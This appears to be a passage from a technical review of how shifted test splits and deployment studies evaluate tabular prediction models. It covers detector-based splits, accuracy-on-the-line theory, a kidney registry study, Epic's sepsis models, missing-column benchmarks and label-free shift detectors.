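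No study described so far fills all four cells for several models. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues trained a regression on full data and on cut data but scored both fits on random test rows. The age split by Liu and colleagues kept both groups in the training data, so it tests only a change in the mix of groups. Ginanjar and colleagues filled the top-left and bottom-right cells for their linear model, but only the bottom-right cell for the other models.

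### What a split on the inputs can and cannot change

A detector-based split sends a row to the test set if its score s(x) is above a threshold t. If the score depends only on the inputs, the split cannot change p(y|x). The proof takes a few lines. Let T = 1 for rows that go to the test set. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, T = 1) = p(T = 1 | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(T = 1 | x)

Take any x with s(x) above t. Every row with these inputs goes to the test set, whatever its target, so both p(T = 1 | x, y) and p(T = 1 | x) equal 1. What remains is

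p(y | x, T = 1) = p(y | x)

The same argument works for the training rows, where T = 0. It also works if the builder chooses rows partly at random, as long as the randomness has nothing to do with y. *Rethinking GA2Ms* makes the same assumption about its own splits, that selection depends on the inputs and not on the target.

The split can still change p(y), because the overall rate in the test set is an average of p(y|x) over the test inputs:

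p(y | T = 1) = average of p(y | x) over rows with s(x) > t

For example, splitting the home loan table by income band at a confidence threshold of 0.75 produces a default rate of 10% in the training set and 40% in the test set, although the default rate within each band stays the same.

Such a split therefore tests covariate shift and whatever label shift follows from it. It can't create concept shift. It also can't create strict label shift unless the inputs determine the target exactly, because strict label shift otherwise changes p(y|x). This is a serious limitation for tabular data, where Liu and colleagues attributed most of the accuracy lost between places to concept shift. A model's score on a detector-based split doesn't measure how well it would predict if the same applicants started repaying less often.

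Under a strict threshold, no inputs appear on both sides of the split. The repayment rate for the test inputs is unchanged, but a model can get it badly wrong because the training rows contain no examples of those inputs.

The proof also assumes that the model's inputs include every column used to compute the score. Suppose the lender scores rows partly by region and then deletes the region column. Two applicants who match in every remaining column may come from regions with different repayment rates, so the split can create concept shift. Domain splits often remove a column in this way, which is one reason they can test models under concept shift and detector-based splits can't.

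A score that has memorised labels is another exception. If the builder fits a classifier on the whole table and then scores the same rows, a row's score depends on its own target as well as its inputs. Consider the 500 low-income applicants at home, of whom 300 repay. The classifier knows that such people usually repay, so it is confident about those who did. For a defaulter, it has a general rule pointing one way and a memorised label pointing the other, and it ends up unsure. Suppose the low-confidence test set takes 150 of the 200 defaulters and 30 of the 300 repayers:

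| | Repay | Default | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low-income applicants | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Training side | 270 | 50 | 84% |
| Test side | 30 | 150 | 17% |

Applicants with the same income now repay at very different rates in the training and test sets. The split has created concept shift, and the shift is artificial because test and training applicants cannot be told apart by income. Every sensible model will do worse than a coin toss on the test set.

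This might explain the linear model's 27% accuracy on the Adult OOD rows. On any set of rows chosen by inputs alone, the best possible rule for a two-class target is right at least half the time, so a score that low means that either the model extrapolated badly or the labels influenced which rows were chosen. Scoring each row with a classifier trained on other rows removes the second possibility.

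### The model that builds the split

A score can depend on the inputs alone and still favour some models over others. For example, three models might each be wrong on 100 of the same 1,000 rows, and the builder uses the first model's 100 errors as the test set. The second model is wrong on 70 of those test rows, perhaps because it is a similar kind of network, and the third is wrong on 20.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 rows | Accuracy on the test set |
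|---|---|---|
| The builder's own | 90% | 0% |
| Similar to the builder's | 90% | 30% |
| Different from the builder's | 90% | 80% |

The three models are equally good, but the test set ranks them higher the less they resemble the model used to build it. A split based on that model's low-confidence rows also favors models unlike it, though less strongly, because models tend to be unsure about the rows they get wrong.

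The strongest evidence comes from test sets that researchers deliberately selected using models' results. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset on the usual ID data and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. Most of the datasets contained images, and one contained online comments. The researchers then used an optimiser to search for a subset of OOD examples on which the models' ID and OOD accuracy were as negatively correlated as possible. They chose the subset with one group of models and tested it with another, so a subset could not pass just by fitting the quirks of particular models.

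On wildlife photographs, the correlation between models' in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was 0.89 over all the OOD images and −0.77 over a chosen subset of up to 1,000 (16%). On chest X-rays, it was 0.86 over all the OOD images and −0.60 over a chosen subset with 77% of them. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong.

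The last of these results matters most for detector-based splits. Selecting the examples that models find hardest, with no other shift, made ID accuracy nearly useless for predicting the OOD ranking. A low-confidence split also selects hard rows, so some reordering is expected.

Salaudeen and colleagues interpret the negatively correlated subsets as signs that models rely on misleading shortcuts. They point out that such subsets need not exist. On one dataset of drawings and photographs, they could reach a correlation of −0.3 on only 6% of the OOD images, compared with about three quarters of the X-rays. Their argument is reasonable, but they searched for subsets with exactly this pattern, so the subsets' size is more informative than their correlations.

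*Rethinking GA2Ms* provides the only direct comparison of two ways of building shifted splits for tables, and it is inconclusive. On the 16 remaining tables split using nearest neighbours, LightGBM's R² fell by an average of 0.31 more than the spline model's, compared with 0.07 on the 6 tables split using the smoother support-vector regression. A bias against trees would produce a difference in this direction, since nearest neighbours predict local averages much as trees do.

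However, two extreme tables account for much of the difference, and the medians are closer, at 0.12 and 0.08. The spline model's two worst failures, on the computer-activity tables that the researchers excluded, also happened on support-vector cuts. Both searches finished on 29 tables, so scoring both models on both sets of cuts for those tables would be a much better test.

In the studies by Ginanjar and colleagues, the classifier behind the detector was presumably a neural network, because both detectors were designed for networks. That would put the competing networks at a disadvantage against boosted trees. The published scores show little sign of this, since most networks and trees kept the order they had on the usual splits. To rule it out, someone building a split could average the scores of several dissimilar models, or make a separate split with each model and check whether the ranking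 holds.

### Why ID and OOD accuracy often rise together

Shifted splits often leave the order of models nearly unchanged. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to transformers, mainly on images, and scored them on ID and OOD test sets. They plotted OOD against ID accuracy after transforming both with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many shifts, all the models lay close to one straight line. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and a later imitation of its test set, the line had an R² of 0.997 over 1,060 models. Accuracy was lower on the later test set, but the order of the models was almost the same.

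They explain this with a simple model of the data. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and the d inputs of a row follow a normal distribution around the class average, μ or −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes the average and the spread:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α shrinks or stretches the useful signal, Δ is a random direction of length 1, β is how far the average moves in that direction, and γ scales the noise. A linear classifier multiplies the inputs by weights θ and predicts from the sign of the result. Its ID accuracy is Φ(m), where m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) is the distance from the class average to the decision boundary in standard deviations. Putting the shifted values into the same formula gives

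Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ)

The first term is a line through zero with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so the cosine of this angle is close to zero. With α/γ = 0.7, models with 95% and 85% ID accuracy score about 88% and 77% after the shift, in the same order.

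Their theorem makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier is no further from the line than

(β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for tables than for images because a table has far fewer inputs. With β/(γσ) = 1, α/γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem places the OOD accuracy of a model with 85% ID accuracy between about 84% and 86% for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 numbers), but between 67% and 95% for a table with 20 columns. The bound is a worst case, so ID and OOD accuracy may still follow a line on real tables, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

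The argument also needs several conditions, and Miller and colleagues discuss what happens without them:

- **The shift must not depend on the models.** If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction Δ, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy can be far from linear. A detector-based split comes closer to this case than most, since a model's own scores decide which rows go to the test set.
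- **The spread of the inputs must keep its shape.** Adding the same amount of noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images gave a line with an R² of only 0.44. Noise with the same pattern of correlations as the images gave 0.93. A split that holds out extreme rows usually changes the spread unevenly, by much more in some columns than in others.
- **Pretraining data must not contain information about the shift.** A model pretrained on such data can lie above the line. This could have applied to tabular foundation models, but Loza and colleagues found no model that was consistently above or below the general trend on their three tasks.

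Training on less data doesn't by itself break the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Models trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of it, stayed on the same line and only moved down it. A two-by-two experiment on tables might show the same for a control set with rows removed at random. If it did, a fall below the line after removing a whole region would suggest that the cause was missing support, not the smaller training set.

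Mania and Sra offer another explanation. As Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) summarise it, a line appears if examples are about as likely in both distributions and a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. If the stronger model is more accurate on every kind of row, changing the mix of rows cannot reverse the order. Models A and B in the reweighting example break this condition, because B is less accurate overall but right more often on the hard applicants.

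### When better ID accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

Teney and colleagues argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the line relating ID to OOD performance can also slope downwards. Their main case is Camelyon17, a tumour detection dataset of tissue images whose OOD images come from an unseen hospital. Miller and colleagues had already found no linear relationship on this dataset, where models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on images from the new hospital.

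Teney and colleagues took ten copies of one network, pretrained with different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. They also used a method that trains 24 versions of the layer at once and pushes them to rely on different features. Among models built from a single pretrained copy, they found a group in which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. They found the same pattern to some extent on four of five other datasets.

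They think earlier studies missed the trade-off because of how those studies sampled models. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten copies together, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. Tabular benchmarks usually report one tuned version of each method, chosen by its ID validation score, so they could miss a similar trade-off.

A small linear example based on their theory shows how it arises. The lender predicts y, the amount an applicant will repay in thousands of dollars, from two columns. The first is an estimate based on income, which equals y plus random noise with a variance of 1 everywhere. The second is a credit bureau's score, which equals y plus noise with a variance of 0.25 in the home region, where the bureau gets good reports, and 4 in the new region, where it gets few. A model that gives weight w to the score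 and 1 − w to the income estimate has an average squared error of (1 − w)² + w² × (the score's noise variance).

| Weight on the bureau's score | Squared error at home | Squared error in the new region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

From the first row to the second, the model improves both at home and in the new region. After that, each improvement at home comes with a worse result in the new region. A lender who picks the model with the lowest home error chooses w = 0.8 and gets the worst result in the new region. Someone who tested only weights up to 0.2 would have concluded that ID and OOD scores rise together.

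The change in the bureau's reliability alters p(y|x), so it is concept shift. A split on the inputs alone can produce it only if the table already contains applicants for whom the score is unreliable. This fits the evidence from Liu and colleagues, whose models followed a line closely only on the two splits where covariate shift dominated.

### Benchmarks that show the line by construction

Researchers have recently asked whether the line reflects a property of models or only how benchmarks are chosen. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, meaning columns or patterns that predict the target in training but not in the new setting. Under those conditions, the line disappears. Most of the leading image and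 text benchmarks they checked still show the line, so those benchmarks can't test for the reliance on spurious features that many robust training methods aim to fix.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* describes one such condition, which is that the misleading correlation must reverse in the new data or become noisy enough. In the example above, the bureau's score becomes 16 times noisier.

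Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays that learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If images from a new hospital also show the tubes, the model still scores very well there, and a model that detects tubes better scores higher on both the original and the new test sets. The flaw would show up only on images of untreated patients.

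Salaudeen and colleagues advise researchers to prefer benchmarks where models' ID and OOD accuracy do not follow a line. This makes sense for testing reliance on shortcuts, but it is a poor general rule. The points may be scattered only because the test set is small or a model is badly fitted. And if the lender's next applicants will differ only in their mix of incomes, a benchmark that follows the line describes its situation correctly, and the ID ranking is a fair guide.

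The line can also appear because a single correlation combines dissimilar tasks or groups of data, such as the easy and hard tasks behind the correlation of 0.81 that Gardner and colleagues report, or the different groups of X-rays in the filtering experiment.

If ID accuracy drives the scores on both a detector-based split and a domain split of the same table, models can rank similarly on the two even when the shifts have nothing in common. Similar rankings therefore don't establish that the detector found rows like those in the new domain. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) addresses this problem for language models with partial correlations. It predicts each OOD score from the ID score, then correlates the residuals. The same calculation on tables would show whether an easily built detector-based split can stand in for a real change of region, since it removes the part of the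 agreement that a random split would have given anyway.

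## What happened to models in use, and whether benchmarks anticipated it

Every split described so far divides rows that have the same columns, recorded in the same way. After a model is put into use, the columns or the way they are recorded can change. For example, a lender's staff may start recording income after tax, or a credit bureau may stop providing its score. Few studies follow tabular models through changes like these, and most of those that do are medical.

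### Nineteen years of a kidney registry

Campos, Rocha and colleagues, in *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, used a Brazilian national registry with about 9.6 million events, such as dialysis sessions and prescriptions, for 67,267 kidney patients from 1997 to 2015. They used these past records to simulate a hospital that retrained its model every year, but no hospital used their models. Each row is one patient in one calendar year, and the target is whether the patient died that year.

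1. From more than 6,200 types of event, keep the 500 columns that were most useful to LightGBM in 1997–2006.
2. For each test year from 2007 to 2015, train on the previous 3, 5, 7 or 10 years, or on everything since 1997.
3. Balance the training rows so that deaths and survivals are equally common. Leave the test year at its natural death rate, which ranged from 4.2% to 26%.
4. Keep the test patients out of the training years, so that the split is both temporal and grouped.

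The tree models trained on all the balanced rows. TabPFN and TabICL got a sample of at most about 3,000 rows per class from the same years. Drift-Resilient TabPFN also received the year of each row.

The table gives averages over the test years for models trained on a ten-year window. PR-AUC summarises precision over all levels of recall, and random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the death rate. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual death rates. The survival ranking is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one who died sooner within two years had the higher predicted risk. It covers only the years to 2013.

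| Model | F1 for deaths | PR-AUC | Calibration error (lower is better) | Survival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.240 | 0.433 |
| LightGBM | 0.247 | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.425 |
| XGBoost | 0.238 | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.445 |
| TabICL | 0.222 | 0.165 | 0.263 | 0.542 |
| TabPFN | 0.221 | 0.155 | 0.215 | 0.420 |
| Random forest | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.089 | 0.377 |

The random forest has the best calibration and the worst F1, while TabICL has the best survival ranking and the worst calibration. Campos and colleagues conclude that robustness is not a single property. That is probably right, but two of the four columns, calibration and survival, are weak evidence for it. A model trained on rows in which half the patients die will predict far too many deaths in a year when a tenth do, so some of the calibration error comes from the balancing and would exist without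 any shift. In the survival column, five of the six models do worse than chance. That column also puts Drift-Resilient TabPFN far behind TabICL, but the paper's year-by-year survival scores for it range from 0.51 to 0.63 and average 0.56, which would put it ahead.

In 2012, new billing rules in the public health system changed how often staff recorded certain medicines, while the death rate stayed about the same. In 2015, the records stop early, and the recorded death rate fell from about 10% to 4.2%. The table shows PR-AUC scores for each period, averaged over all training windows. Campos and colleagues left Drift-Resilient TabPFN out of this comparison. The random forest, which the table omits, came last in every period.

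| Model | Stable years | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| XGBoost | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.138 |
| TabPFN | 0.196 | 0.209 | 0.131 |
| LightGBM | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.101 |

TabICL leads by 0.011 in the stable years, and XGBoost leads by 0.007 in 2015. Campos and colleagues present this as a ranking reversal, but I would not choose a model based on leads this small.

The reported 2015 figures are also inconsistent. One table gives LightGBM an F1 of 0.178 and TabICL 0.109, while another, covering the same ten-year window, gives 0.116 and 0.166. Drift-Resilient TabPFN is ahead of all the other models in both tables. The fall in PR-AUC from the stable years to 2015 is less severe than it looks, because the score for random guessing would also have fallen, from about 0.10 to 0.04.

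The length of the training window changed the models' ranking more clearly. With ten years of training data, LightGBM and XGBoost had a higher average F1 than TabICL and TabPFN. When trained on all data since 1997, TabICL (0.273) and TabPFN (0.263) moved ahead of XGBoost (0.256) and LightGBM (0.241) on the same test years. Benchmarks with one fixed training period per table can't show this reversal.

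Campos and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on outdated recording habits by setting the 11 medicine columns to zero for the 2015 patients. The F1 of all five standard models rose, with TabPFN's going from 0.141 to 0.201 and XGBoost's from 0.149 to 0.181. Links between medicines and deaths that held in earlier years had become misleading, so the models did better without the medicine data. Drift-Resilient TabPFN's F1 fell slightly, from 0.279 to 0.269, when the researchers did this for half of the patients. Its good results here contrast with those of Nguyen and colleagues, who found that it did not close the gap, but few of their datasets involve the change over time that its pretraining imitates.

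### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose medical record software many US hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that warns staff about sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model was a penalised logistic regression, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers checked it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and measured a ROC-AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's fact sheet (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*).

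Distribution shift explains only part of that difference. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered imprecise. The researchers had also excluded warnings that came after a doctor had acted. The two figures therefore measure performance on different tasks and in different hospitals.

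Results for the first version of Epic's sepsis model varied widely between hospitals, with scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. According to TechTarget, a review by Northwell Health researchers of 22 outside studies of Epic's tools found average scores of 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for a readmission model and 0.79 for a model that predicts deterioration.

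Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, built from boosted trees and tuned on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, starting when each system began using it. Epic's own figure was 0.83 to 0.86.

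| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | ROC-AUC | Score cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's figure was about right. The second version also beat the first, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84, at every site, but the cut-off differed between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Benchmarks that report only ROC-AUC don't reveal this problem. All four systems tuned the model locally first, so the study didn't test how well it would have worked without tuning.

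TableShift partly anticipated this. Its sepsis task splits patients by length of stay because a split by hospital produced no performance gap. Wong and colleagues suspect that sepsis is harder to predict when it starts later in a hospital stay, which fits the lower scores in Michigan and Oregon. But the differences between health systems are also large, and TableShift would not have revealed them because it dropped the one hospital split it tried.

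Some models do perform well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, in the emergency departments of another health system and measured a ROC-AUC between 0.906 and 0.960 over 205,005 encounters.

### When a model changes its own test data

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered a body-fluid culture and antibiotics, among other conditions. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert more likely to count as correct. The first version ran silently during the study, so any such effect would favour the second version. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and hospitals had already been getting alerts from the first version. They also scored the second version only up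 to the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, which lowered its ROC-AUC by 0.01 to 0.03.

Lenders face a more severe version of this problem, known as reject inference, because they don't observe outcomes for the applicants they reject. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants would default. Models A and B each flag 200 people and each catch 120 of the defaulters, with 80 defaulters caught by both. If the lender uses A, it lends to the 800 people A did not flag, 80 of whom default. On those loans, A catches none of the defaulters and B catches 40, so B looks far better although the two models are equally good. If the lender had used B, A would look better by the same margin. Both random and temporal splits of the resulting loan table would repeat this error.

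### When the columns change

In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when columns disappear after training. They trained models on 12 complete tables, then removed some columns from the test rows and filled the gaps with each column's training average, or its most common training value if the column was categorical. These are the accuracy ranks of some of the 24 models on the four binary classification tables.

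| Model | All columns | 20% missing | 40% missing | 60% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 1 | 22 | 24 | 24 |
| CatBoost | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 13 | 23 | 23 |
| LightGBM | 5 | 10 | 21 | 22 |
| TabPFN | 7 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| MLP | 13 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| UniPredict | 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

XGBoost fell from third to near the bottom when columns were missing, and UniPredict, a language model adapted to tables, rose to the top. These reversals are much larger than most of those on shifted rows. Rankings changed less on the four tables with numeric targets, where CatBoost stayed first until more than 60% of the columns were missing and LightGBM stayed in the top three. Losing columns that were more closely correlated with the target hurt performance more.

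Missing values in real data are often informative, although filling them all with an average simplifies the test. Epic's second sepsis model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore those scores. Following this advice removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases from the study by Wong and colleagues. Whether a patient has a blood count within an hour depends on how busy the hospital is and how ill the patient looks, and filling in an average would hide both.

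TabFSBench leaves out new columns because a trained model doesn't use them. The lender would have to retrain the model to benefit from a new column, as Liu and colleagues did when they added English proficiency to the census data.

A column can also keep its name while its contents change. Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, simulated this with six tables of gut bacteria, in which most entries are zero. A zero may mean a species is absent or the equipment missed it. They left the labelled context rows unchanged and altered the test rows only in columns they had judged uninformative.

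Replacing zeros with typical amounts, as might happen with more sensitive equipment, did the most damage. TabDPT's ROC-AUC fell by up to 32 points out of 100, while the random forest and XGBoost were much steadier. Adding zeros instead raised TabDPT's score by up to 20 points and lowered the other models' scores. A benchmark with only one of these changes would give a misleading view of TabDPT. The tables have between 54 and 344 patients, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The researchers point out that species missed by weaker equipment would mostly be present in tiny amounts, so the real damage may be smaller.

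### Comparing a constructed split with a real one

If some rows of a table have dates, a researcher can check whether a constructed split picks out the rows that really came later. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this for drug interactions. Their data are not ordinary tables, since they consist of drug pairs labelled with a type of interaction, and most of their models use molecular structures, networks or text. But they also had to choose existing data to stand in for future data, in this case known drugs for drugs that nobody has developed yet.

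Eight ways of dividing drugs into "known" and "new" were compared with a division by approval date. Each drug that a split puts on the wrong side of the cut-off year adds a penalty equal to the number of years between its approval and the cut-off. With a cut-off of 2000, a misplaced drug from 2012 adds 12 and one from 1999 adds 1. A split's consistency index is the largest total penalty among the eight splits divided by that split's own total, so the worst split scores 1.

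A cluster split had the highest index for every cut-off year. It links drugs with similar chemical structures into clusters and assigns whole clusters at random to the known or new side. The researchers reason that similar drugs tend to arrive together, as the hepatitis C antivirals did in the 2010s. Random splits, and splits by how common a drug is, matched the dates poorly.

The procedure as described doesn't explain this result. The expected penalty is

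Σ |approval year − cut-off year| × P(drug lands on the wrong side)

If the share of new drugs is the same, a drug is equally likely to land on the wrong side of the split whether it moves alone or with its cluster. A cluster split and a random split should therefore have the same average penalty over many random draws. Shen and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, so perhaps the cluster split had a different share of new drugs, or the description omits a step.

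The index also compares lists of drugs, not model scores, so a split with a high index could still rank models differently from a split by date. The ranking did change between the random and cluster splits. EmerGNN, a network that uses a graph of biomedical facts, was best on the random split, while two methods based on language models were best on the cluster split. Those two use descriptions of the drugs, which exist because the "new" drugs in the test are actually old. A lender could run the same check on a detector-based split by counting how many of the chosen rows are among its latest loans. Nobody appears to have published such a check for an ordinary table.

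### Predicting failure without labels

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new rows before their labels exist. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold using held-out rows from the training distribution. If the model is right on 88% of those rows, the threshold is the confidence level that 88% of them exceed. If only 80% of the new rows exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 80%.

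*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models on 29 shifted datasets, 27 of images and two of text. It measured how well each method ranked the models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for the reverse. It counts a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7. The table shows thresholded confidence and a method based on how often models agree with each other.

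| Dataset | Shift | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificially damaged photos | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Artificially damaged photos | 0.62 | 0.74 | 2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photos | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert | X-rays of one patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

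Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work on artificial damage and mostly fail on natural shifts, although only two methods were effective on TinyImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged images. At least half of the methods were effective on only eight of the 29 datasets. On the new hospital's images, the model that the agreement method rated highest would probably have been a poor choice. The results may not carry over to tables. One of the better methods checks whether predictions stay the same after small changes to an image, and it has no obvious equivalent for tables.

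CALD, the retraining method by Nguyen and colleagues, has a simpler aim, which is to raise an alarm when accuracy has dropped. It trains a tabular foundation model to change its predictions for a new batch, then measures the model's error on the labelled ID rows. This error tends to be lower if the batch is unfamiliar. CALD first runs the same test on 50 ID batches of 128 rows, and it raises an alarm if the error for a new batch is below the 5th percentile of those errors. With settings fixed in advance, the false alarm rate on unshifted data is at most about 7%.

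Seven of the 14 datasets are ordinary tables. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if accuracy drops by more than 4.8 points. The last three columns give the share of runs in which a method was correct, meaning that it flagged the two harmful shifts and did not flag the rest. Relative Mahalanobis compares a row's distance from its nearest class with its distance from the data as a whole.

| Table | Accuracy drop (points) | CALD with TabPFN | CALD with TabICL | Relative Mahalanobis |
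|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −9.4 (a rise) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Diabetes readmission | −2.3 (a rise) | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Credit default | 2.8 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Census income | 3.1 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Bank marketing | 4.4 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Heart disease | 15.6 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Covertype | 83.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CALD has no clear advantage on these tables. It caught more of the harmful shifts than relative Mahalanobis distance but raised more false alarms, and 10 of the 15 older detectors beat it on heart disease. Its strongest results come from the image and text datasets. The line between harmful and benign shifts is also somewhat arbitrary. For example, an alarm about a 4.4-point loss on the bank table counts as false, though a lender might well want to know about it.

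Nguyen and colleagues state that CALD is not meant for pure label shift or concept shift. In the loan table's concept-shift region, the inputs don't change, so thresholded confidence would still predict 75% accuracy, ten points too high, and nothing would trigger a CALD alarm.
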